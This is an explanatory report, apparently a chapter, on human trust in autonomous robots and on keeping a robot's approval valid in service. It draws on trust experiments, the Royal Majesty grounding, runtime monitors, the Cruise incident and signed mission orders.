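The film makes officers much more willing to launch but no better at choosing. The test results leave average willingness unchanged, so a researcher who measured only the average would conclude that they had no effect.

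### What makes people trust a robot

Hancock and colleagues combined studies on trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010, taking 69 correlations from ten papers and 47 experimental effects from eleven. Trust correlated at 0.34 with the robot's performance, which includes its reliability and its rate of false alarms. The correlations with characteristics of the person (0.09) and of the surroundings (0.11) were small enough that the true values could be zero, although few studies had examined them.

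The correlation of 0.34 supports the idea that good performance earns trust, but performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34²). Some of the rest is probably measurement error, and some comes from things that no test of the robot would change.

In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues followed up by sorting 21 studies from 2011 to 2020 according to what made people vulnerable to the robot, such as its weight or its requests for personal information. Trust was most likely to rise in studies where people depended on a robot without knowing how competent it was. McKenna and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on performance in such situations. However, their model found no significant difference between the groups, so the analysis does not show that performance matters more than the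 other factors.

Hancock later extended the original analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the robot still affected trust more than the person did, but some human factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, also affected it. These findings concern what is associated with higher trust, but an officer also needs to know whether people withdraw their trust when a robot no longer deserves it.

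### Following a robot that has just failed

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly students. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once each volunteer was in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

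*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly. In further trials, some volunteers followed it even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. People began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

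The samples were small. Even if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot they have seen fail, up to a fifth of similar people might refuse. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. Even so, the researchers had expected people to ignore the faulty robot, and nobody in the main experiment did.

In the researchers' earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that time pressure in a realistic emergency made people treat the robot as an authority figure. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that danger may also increase reliance, partly because people in danger are glad to hand over responsibility.

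If so, the gap between simulation and reality affects operators as well as robots. An officer who overrules a faulty robot in a quiet simulator may obey the same robot at sea with an alarm sounding. Testers should therefore test officers under time pressure, with noise and other work to do. They should also not expect a warning given in the morning to protect anyone in the afternoon, given the example of the volunteers who had been told that the robot had broken down.

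### From one task to another

A test shows a robot doing certain tasks, and the operator has to decide how far to trust it with others. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied how people make this decision. They recruited 32 people, average age 24, through an online advertisement and flyers on a university campus. A real robot fetched household objects or moved around a room, and a car in virtual reality parked or drove through junctions. In each setting, participants watched two demonstrations, either both successful or both failed. Before and after watching, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot or car with three other tasks.

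Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, ratings for tasks of the same kind, such as picking up an apple after the robot had picked up a cup, differed from the rating for the observed task by an average of 0.28 points. For tasks of the other kind, such as following a person, the average difference was 1.78 points. Some trust carried over even between unlike tasks. After successes, trust carried over more readily to tasks that people considered easier.

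These habits are sensible, and they suggest that people will not treat a certificate for open water as proof that a robot can handle a harbour. But participants judged similarity by how the tasks looked to them. Avoiding a wooden boat seems almost the same task to an officer as avoiding a steel ship, but the two may be very different for a robot that uses sonar. The search robot, for example, broke its limit sixteen times as often near wooden boats. A test report should therefore name the tasks that look alike to people but differ for the robot.

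Participants also changed their ratings after only two demonstrations. By the calculation testers use for field trials, two successes rule out only failure rates above 78%. Observers can reasonably learn something from two flawless runs, but they are very little evidence that a robot is reliable.

### Bad luck and bad conduct

Two failures can do the same damage and still affect trust differently. The search robot might enter a shipping lane because its compass has drifted, or because its planning software put finishing early above the limit. Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, describe a game that separates such cases. A person and a robot search an area for targets over ten rounds, and the robot behaves in one of three ways:

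| Target the robot collects | Team score | Robot's own score | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 | Good work |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 | Poor performance |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 | Gain at the team's expense |

After each round, participants decide whether to add the robot's score to the team's without knowing what it has collected. They then see the result. These ten decisions measure behaviour, and participants answer a questionnaire at the end. Someone who cares only about the team's score should be equally likely to reject a robot that collects red circles and one that collects pink triangles. If people reject one of them more often, they are responding to something other than the loss.

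About 100 people played online for $4 each. Trivedi and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that the moral violation significantly affected trust, but they don't say how large the effect was. They planned to repeat the study in a realistic 3D office with about 100 more people.

If people do react more strongly to selfish behaviour, that need not be irrational. A drifting compass gives an officer reason to doubt the robot's navigation, but software that breaks one limit to go faster may break others too, so the officer has reason to doubt it more widely. The danger is that officers will blame the robot's character, when a person chose how the software weighs speed against limits and can change it. Testers should report the cause of each failure as well as its consequences, so that officers can tell a worn part from software that gives speed too much weight.

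### Showing people the record

In most of these experiments people watched or worked with a robot, but an officer will more often read a summary of someone else's trials. Hobbs and colleagues note that a good reputation raises people's initial trust in a system, though experts in the work it takes over may trust it less. Neither finding shows that the reputation improved people's decisions.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) addressed the question more directly. Participants in a simulated combat task decided whether to shoot, using an aid designed to recognise friendly soldiers. The researchers told some participants how reliable the aid's "unknown" responses were. Those participants matched their decisions to the actual reliability better than participants who had to work it out for themselves.

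This result is encouraging for people who write test reports, because a single accurate figure helped. But the participants were in an easier position than someone relying on a robot's certificate. Their figure was correct for their task, whereas a figure from trials in a calm bay may be wrong in a busy strait. They also used the aid repeatedly, while an officer may have to make one launch decision and never learn whether it was sound.

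Evidence from working crews would be more useful than further studies of students. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) concluded that researchers had seriously neglected the armed forces' trust in such systems. The review describes that trust as underdeveloped, but also quotes a senior US Navy commander who warned against trusting the systems too much.

### Rovers in the Atacama Desert

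Hobbs and colleagues describe a trial in which the European Space Agency (ESA) tested an autonomous rover in Chile's Atacama Desert to prepare for a mission to Mars. The rover performed as expected for several days, and as the operators learned to trust it, they switched to high-level commands and gave it increasingly complex work. With a high-level command, operators might send a rover to an outcrop and let its software choose the route.

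ESA ran at least two trials in the desert. In one, by ESA's account, the team watched a rover called Seeker drive out of sight and then followed it only by radio. They had programmed a 6-kilometre loop, which would take most of a day at the rover's top speed of 0.9 kilometres per hour. The usual wind dropped, the rover grew dangerously warm, and the team had to stop it around midday. It covered 5.1 kilometres. In the other trial, which lasted five days, controllers worked from a centre in Harwell, England (ESA, 2013).

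The operators' change of commands is good evidence that they trusted the rover, because they handed over real decisions about a real machine. It is weaker evidence that they trusted it to the right degree, because nobody gave a second team an unreliable rover to see whether that team would hold back. A rover with a fault that appeared only in dust storms would have earned just as much trust over several clear days. Seeker's trouble came from the weather, and a team that had rehearsed only on windy days might never have learned that a still day could stop it. Operators should therefore extend a robot's freedom only in conditions where they have watched it work.

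### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Long success can also make people stop checking. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt. A 1997 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship was about 17 miles off course.

The antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose within an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for drift from wind and current. It sounded a brief alarm and showed small abbreviations on its display, but nobody noticed. The autopilot could not detect the change and steered by the estimates for more than 30 hours.

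The officers plotted the ship's position regularly and believed this checked the autopilot, but they took the positions from the same GPS receiver that the autopilot used. The ship had a separate radio navigation system that would have revealed the error. Near the coast, the second officer could not find an expected buoy. Because the GPS showed the ship on course, he told the captain that he had seen it. He also took no action when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead.

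The board listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the company's training, the system's design and the procedures for using it. These officers were trained and had a whole night and day to notice the problem, so the Georgia Tech result is not limited to startled students.

The officers needed to know how GPS could fail and what a failure would look like. Distrusting it in general would not have helped, since it was the best instrument on the bridge when it worked. If someone had disconnected the antenna as an exercise, without telling the watch, the company could have learned that neither the crew nor the autopilot would notice. The search robot could fail in the same way, by drifting into another area and reporting that it had searched area A. Its officer should check its track against something independent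 of its navigation, such as a known wreck on the seabed.

### Preparing operators

Operators who take part in tests can learn such things before they matter. The trust scale that Hobbs and colleagues propose requires operators to take part from level 8, where they must also judge the system in conditions known to cause errors.

If a robot fails once in 100 trials, an operator who watches 30 ordinary trials has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. To make sure operators see failures, testers have to stage them, for example by blocking the sonar, or replay recordings of real ones.

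Badly presented failures can also make people trust a robot too little. Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to expect automation to be perfect and quickly lose trust when it errs. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch a system off after a single mistake. Testers should show each failure with its cause and how often it happens. For example, if they show an operator that the robot missed a wooden boat, they should also say how rarely it misses steel ships.

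Operators can also practise judging the robot before it acts. In one method that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the software selects an action but does not carry it out, and operators check the choice. Testers could also ask the operator to state, before each trial, the chance that the robot will succeed. If an operator says 95% before each of 100 trials and the robot succeeds in 80, the operator is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Testers should make this comparison separately for calm and rough water, because an operator who always says 80% could be right on average and still be unable to tell when to keep the robot aboard.

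Above all, operators should state when they would decline to use the robot. Testers could give an officer 40 mission descriptions, half of them outside the tested conditions because of faster ships, wooden boats or a stronger current. An officer who would launch on all 40 knows that the robot passed its tests, but not what the tests covered. Officers should write down their refusals before an urgent mission arises, because the evacuation experiment suggests that people's judgement is much worse under pressure. A commander would then have to give a reason for overruling a refusal.

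### Earning trust and producing it

Some people object to the aim of building trust. They think engineers should make robots trustworthy, and that anything more engineers do to raise trust is persuasion.

Experiments on repairing trust lend some support to the objection. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) ran a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, in which a robot made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust if the robot offered it when asking people to follow it again. An apology takes one line of text to program and doesn't change the failure rate, so if the robot still has the fault, a well-timed apology makes people less safe by persuading them to trust it again.

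*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes a less clear case. In two experiments with a total of 54 participants, a robot advised a simulated soldier on whether to send an armoured robot into buildings first. Sending the armoured robot took about 15 seconds but prevented injury. In one version, the advising robot learned how much each participant valued health relative to saving time and adopted the same priorities. When it started without good information about people's priorities, this version earned more trust and higher performance ratings from participants, but the team did no better by objective measures. When it started with good information, adapting brought no clear benefit.

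The rise in trust could be persuasion, since results did not improve. But two people can reasonably want different advice when the safer option takes longer. An officer therefore has good reason to put more trust in a robot's advice on such choices if it reflects the officer's own priorities, but not to put more trust in its report of whether a gunman is in the building. A questionnaire with a single question about trust would not separate trust in the robot's advice from trust in its factual reports.

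The objection is right about what engineers should work on, but it leaves out the operator. A trustworthy robot can't find mines if nobody will launch it, and it can still do harm if an officer sends it somewhere it was never meant to go. Somebody has to brief officers on what the tests found, and that briefing will affect their trust. A fair way to judge it is to give it for a sound robot and a faulty one, as in the example of the two search robots, and see whether officers choose better afterwards. By that standard, a briefing that persuades officers to leave the faulty robot ashore has worked, even though it lowered their trust. Developers have little reason to write such a briefing about their own product, so the independent team that looked for defeaters should write it.

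## What keeps an approval valid after the robot is in service?

A briefing describes a robot as it was during its tests, but the robot and its surroundings keep changing. Barnacles on the search robot's sonar might cut its range from 5,000 metres to 4,000, the minimum it needs to get clear of a ship travelling at 12 knots. A new 25-knot ferry would require a range of more than 8,300 metres, so the approval would no longer cover the ferry's route even if the robot were in perfect condition. Opponents who learn that the robot keeps 1,000 metres from every vessel can also close a channel to it by anchoring two boats less than 2,000 metres apart.

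The owner can catch some of these changes by testing the sonar against a known target before each launch and repeating the traffic survey every year. Software updates are harder to manage, because one update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet at once. Kusnirakova and Buhnova, in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed standards for automated driving current between 2016 and 2022. Only seven provided for updates to a certified system without an authority having to repeat the whole certification.

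### Retraining the sonar software

Suppose the software that recognises vessels in the search robot's sonar echoes too often misses wooden boats, so engineers retrain it with more recordings of them. They change nothing else. How much of the earlier evidence survives depends on whether it involved this software:

| Earlier evidence | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computer check of the 15 transitions | Keep | The mission orders are the same |
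| Sea trials of speed and turning | Keep | The hull and motors are the same |
| Timing tests on the robot's own computer | Repeat | The new model may run more slowly |
| Simulations of getting clear of ships | Repeat | The new model may detect ships later |
| Sonar trials with boats at known positions | Replay the recordings, then run some new trials | The new model may interpret the same echoes differently |
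| The 299 final field trials | Keep as recordings, but not as passes | A different version of the software passed them |

Replaying is cheap because it needs no ship. Engineers feed the recorded echoes to both versions and count the vessels each one misses. They must leave out any recordings they used for retraining. The results might be:

| Vessels | Recorded encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
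|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1,900 | 6 | 10 |
| Wooden | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 2,000 | 14 | 12 |

The total has fallen, but the robot now misses more steel ships. The increase could be due to chance, so the engineers should look at each steel ship that the old version detected and the new one missed. If most of them were at anchor, the retraining has probably created a new weakness, and the new sea trials should focus on anchored ships.

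A replay cannot test everything that follows a detection. If the new version detected a boat a minute earlier, the robot would turn a minute earlier, and the rest of the recording would no longer match what its sonar would pick up. Simulation and sea trials have to cover the rest of the encounter.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Developers who update their software often object that they can't repeat every test after each update. At one field trial per day, repeating all 299 trials would take about ten months, and a developer who updates monthly would release about ten new versions in that time.

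Choosing tests by their relevance to the change, as in the sonar example, works well when a robot consists of parts with clear boundaries and someone has recorded which evidence depends on which part. It works badly inside a learned model, because retraining it to recognise wooden boats can affect how it recognises steel ones. Testers should therefore replay every recording after any retraining, however small, and select tests by relevance only for changes to the rest of the robot.

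They should also repeat a random sample of the tests they considered irrelevant. If one of these gives a different result, their record of dependencies is wrong, and they need to retest more widely. They should compare each version with the one the authority approved as well as with its predecessor. If each update is allowed to miss 0.1 percentage points more vessels than the last, ten updates could raise the share of missed vessels from 0.7% to 1.7% without any of them failing the comparison with its predecessor.

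Good archives make retesting affordable. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, recommend saving the data from each scenario so that engineers can rerun the scenario after fixing a fault. Their company, QinetiQ, runs test ranges for the British military and keeps trial records for at least seven years. Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust* describes four stages of testing for fleets of drones that receive updates by radio: separate parts, the whole system in simulation, real electronics connected to a simulation, and real flights. If a developer puts each update through these stages in order, only updates that pass the first three will need flight time.

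### Robots that go on learning

A robot that learns while it works has no fixed version to approve. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that it may even learn during a test, so repeating the test could give a different result. Kusnirakova and Buhnova list earlier proposals for "dynamic certification", in which modelling and testing continue throughout a system's life, and for autonomous systems that certify themselves. Self-certification is risky for a robot out of contact, because a fault in its sensors may also affect its assessment of whether it is still fit to work.

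Some laws now let an authority approve planned changes to a product along with the product itself. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its maker specified at the original one. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices that use AI. For the search robot, a plan might allow monthly retraining if the new model misses no more steel or wooden vessels than the approved one on a secret set of recordings, and runs at least as fast. A new type of sonar would fall outside the plan. The robot could collect recordings at sea but would learn from them only ashore, where testers could examine the new model before the next launch.

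Authorities are also asking for more evidence gathered in service, as the UN regulation on self-driving cars does. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. If hard braking doubles in the month after an update, the authority can ask why before anyone is hurt. A robot out of contact can't report anything until it returns, so it needs a way to contain its own mistakes in the meantime.

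### How a simple controller takes over

A runtime monitor is software that checks limits during operation and triggers a safe response when the robot is about to break one. In the simplex arrangement, a second, simpler controller provides the safe response. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed simplex in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. The complex controller may contain learned software that nobody can fully verify. Engineers verify the simple controller and the rule for switching to it, which stay the same when the complex controller changes.

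Suppose the search robot has lost its link and is 10 metres deep, heading towards a shipping lane. It must stay 1,000 metres from the lane unless it is at least 20 metres deep. Every five seconds, the software goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a course and speed.
2. The monitor estimates the distance to the lane and how wrong that estimate could be.
3. It calculates how close the robot could get if it followed the proposal until the next check and only then turned away.
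4. If the answer is at least 1,000 metres, the monitor passes the proposal to the motors.
5. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over and turns the robot away.
6. The monitor ends the current goal as a "constraint", and the mission orders determine the next one.

With the current behind it, the robot approaches the lane at up to 2 metres per second, so it can get 10 metres closer between checks. Trials have shown that turning brings it at most another 60 metres closer. Its navigation error is at most 2% of the distance travelled since its last satellite fix, or 100 metres after 5 kilometres. The monitor therefore has to switch controllers when the estimated distance falls below 1,170 metres. At an estimated 1,178 metres, the robot continues. Five seconds later the estimate is 1,168 metres, and the simple controller takes over. Even with the largest allowed error and the widest turn, the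 robot stays 1,008 metres from the lane.

The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. If it waited until the robot was 1,000 metres from the lane, the turn would break the limit. The simple controller also has to keep the robot within its other limits. If a fishing boat lies on the side away from the lane, turning could bring the robot too close to the boat, so engineers have to verify what the controller does when the lane and a boat are both nearby. They also have to prevent the two controllers from repeatedly taking over from each other, for example by keeping the simple one in charge until the robot is 200 metres further from the lane.

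### False alarms and missed violations

A monitor that rarely misses a violation may raise many false alarms. Suppose the search robot meets 1,000 vessels. If it does nothing, 950 of them will pass 1,300 metres away and 50 will pass 900 metres away. The monitor predicts each distance with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and it raises an alarm when the prediction falls below a set threshold:

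| Alarm threshold | False alarms (of 950) | Missed violations (of 50) | Chance of a false alarm in a mission with ten safe vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1.3 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 1,100 m | 22 | 1.1 | 21% |
| 1,200 m | 151 | 0.07 | 82% |

With the highest threshold, the robot would almost never come too close to a vessel, but it would abandon most of its searches unnecessarily, and nobody could tell it to carry on. A crew that keeps recovering a robot with half a survey may be tempted to switch the monitor off, which would be worse than a lower threshold. The authority should therefore approve the threshold along with the monitor, after considering how serious a near miss and a lost survey would each be.

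Engineers can also require two alarms in a row. With the 1,100-metre threshold and independent errors, this would cut false alarms from 22 to about 0.5, but it would double the missed violations and leave less time to turn. If the same layer of warm water distorts both readings, requiring a second alarm would remove few false alarms. Better sensors reduce both false alarms and missed violations, so they may be worth more than adjusting the threshold further.

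### When the monitor's information is wrong

The monitor in the shipping-lane example allows for 100 metres of navigation error. If a motor cable has shifted the compass by 5 degrees, the robot could be about 436 metres off course after 5 kilometres. It might then be only 732 metres from the lane when the monitor switches controllers, even though the log would show that the robot had kept to its limit.

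A second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If two sonars each miss one vessel in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vessel only once in 10,000 encounters. If all the misses come from the same layer of warm water, both will miss it once in 100, so the second sonar adds nothing. For navigation, the robot could check the measured depth of the seabed against its chart, a check that does not depend on the compass. Over a flat seabed, though, the depths might match even if the robot were far off course.

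Software can also misinterpret good sensor readings and choose the wrong safety response. This happened to a driverless car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

### The suspension of Cruise

At about 9.30 that evening, an unknown driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, according to California DMV (2023). She survived with severe injuries.

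The engineering firm Exponent later found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). One of its cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view until the car stopped. The software detected them briefly but did not track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

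Pulling over is often the right response to a fault or a minor collision, so a monitor that checked only for a slow, orderly move to the kerb would have allowed the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved. For a robot that is out of contact, designers have to decide beforehand what it should do after hitting someone, and testers have to stage such collisions with dummies, including one in which the dummy is trapped underneath.

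The next day, Cruise showed officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test driverless cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both safety and misrepresentation as grounds. The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond just as badly. It let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. The suspension had no end date, and to regain the testing permit Cruise had to show it had corrected the deficiencies.

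Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million over its incomplete reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and to summarise software updates that it expected to affect driving. Two months later, Cruise admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Fortune, 2024).

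The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. If it had received the full video on the first day, it could have decided much sooner whether the other cars should stay on the road.

California's 2026 rules let the DMV impose narrower limits, for example on where or how fast a company's cars may drive. In November 2026, it banned Waymo's driverless freeway trips but let the company's service on ordinary streets continue. The ban also shows why an update needs its own evidence. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its software in June after 13 incidents in construction zones. Waymo later resumed freeway service, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101.

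Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in the earlier incidents near San Francisco, the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Fixing one of these faults would not fix the other. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. To provide it, testers should count the closures the cars meet rather than the miles they drive, and include cases in which another hazard pushes a car towards the closed lane.

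### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on a flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed, what it did and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. For the search robot, the record should include the distances the sonar reported, the limits the monitor was checking, which controller was in charge and why each goal ended. A track on a chart would show that the robot had turned away from area A, but not whether it had responded to a real boat or a false detection.

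The Cruise case suggests that the company being investigated should not be the only one able to open the recorder. Its engineers need the data to repair faults, but an accident investigator should be able to copy it directly and in full. Someone the robot has injured might be entitled to the recording of the minutes around the accident, but not to hours of video of strangers. A navy will want to keep its sonar data secret even from civilian investigators, so it needs an independent military investigator with the right clearance.

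To save the record if the robot sinks, engineers can store it in a capsule that floats free, and the robot can transmit a short summary each time it surfaces. The summary might contain only the time, position, current goal and any alarms, since underwater robots often have slow links. Encryption can protect the record if an enemy captures the robot. Brutzman and colleagues propose asymmetric encryption, in which the robot carries a key that can lock the data but not unlock it, and the navy keeps the key that can.

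Lost robots can also distort the safety record. Suppose a navy runs 100 missions, three robots disappear, and the other 97 return with logs that show no violations. The worst violations may have happened on the missions without logs, for example if a ship hit a robot that had surfaced in its path. Until somebody finds out what happened, the authority should count the three missions as possible failures.

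### Orders that arrive late, altered or not at all

An approved robot is safe only if it receives the orders that its commander approved. A digital signature would reveal whether a fault or an enemy had changed them, for example by reducing a minimum depth from 20 metres to 2. The commander's computer puts the orders into a standard layout, so that a stray space makes no difference, then calculates a short code from the text and signs it with a secret key. The robot recalculates the code from the text it receives and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one digit has changed, the check fails and the robot rejects the orders. The robot should check software updates the same way, and also confirm that the new version is the one listed on its qualification card.

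Each order needs a number and an expiry time as well as a signature, because an enemy could record last week's genuine order to enter a harbour and send it again with its signature still valid. The robot can also use the numbers to detect a missing message, but only once a later message arrives. If it receives message 6 and then message 8, it can tell that it missed message 7, which might have been an order to hold fire.

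Brutzman and colleagues suggest recording all messages in a distributed ledger, with copies in several places, but leave the idea for future work. They imagine an enemy who captures an armed robot, disables its safeguards and makes it attack a friendly or neutral force. The ledger would show that the commander had signed no such order and that no messages were missing. A neutral country might not believe a ledger kept only by the navy under suspicion, so an outside body should also hold a copy. Even then, the ledger would prove nothing about an order sent by another route or signed with a stolen key.

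A robot that is out of contact will not learn that its approval has been withdrawn. Suppose the search robot leaves at eight in the morning on a twelve-hour mission without contact. At noon, an identical robot elsewhere hits a boat because of a software fault, and the authority suspends the approval. The search robot has the same fault, but it will keep working in a busy strait until eight in the evening. The authority should therefore limit how long any approved robot may work without contact, based on how long it would accept a robot with a known fault staying at sea.
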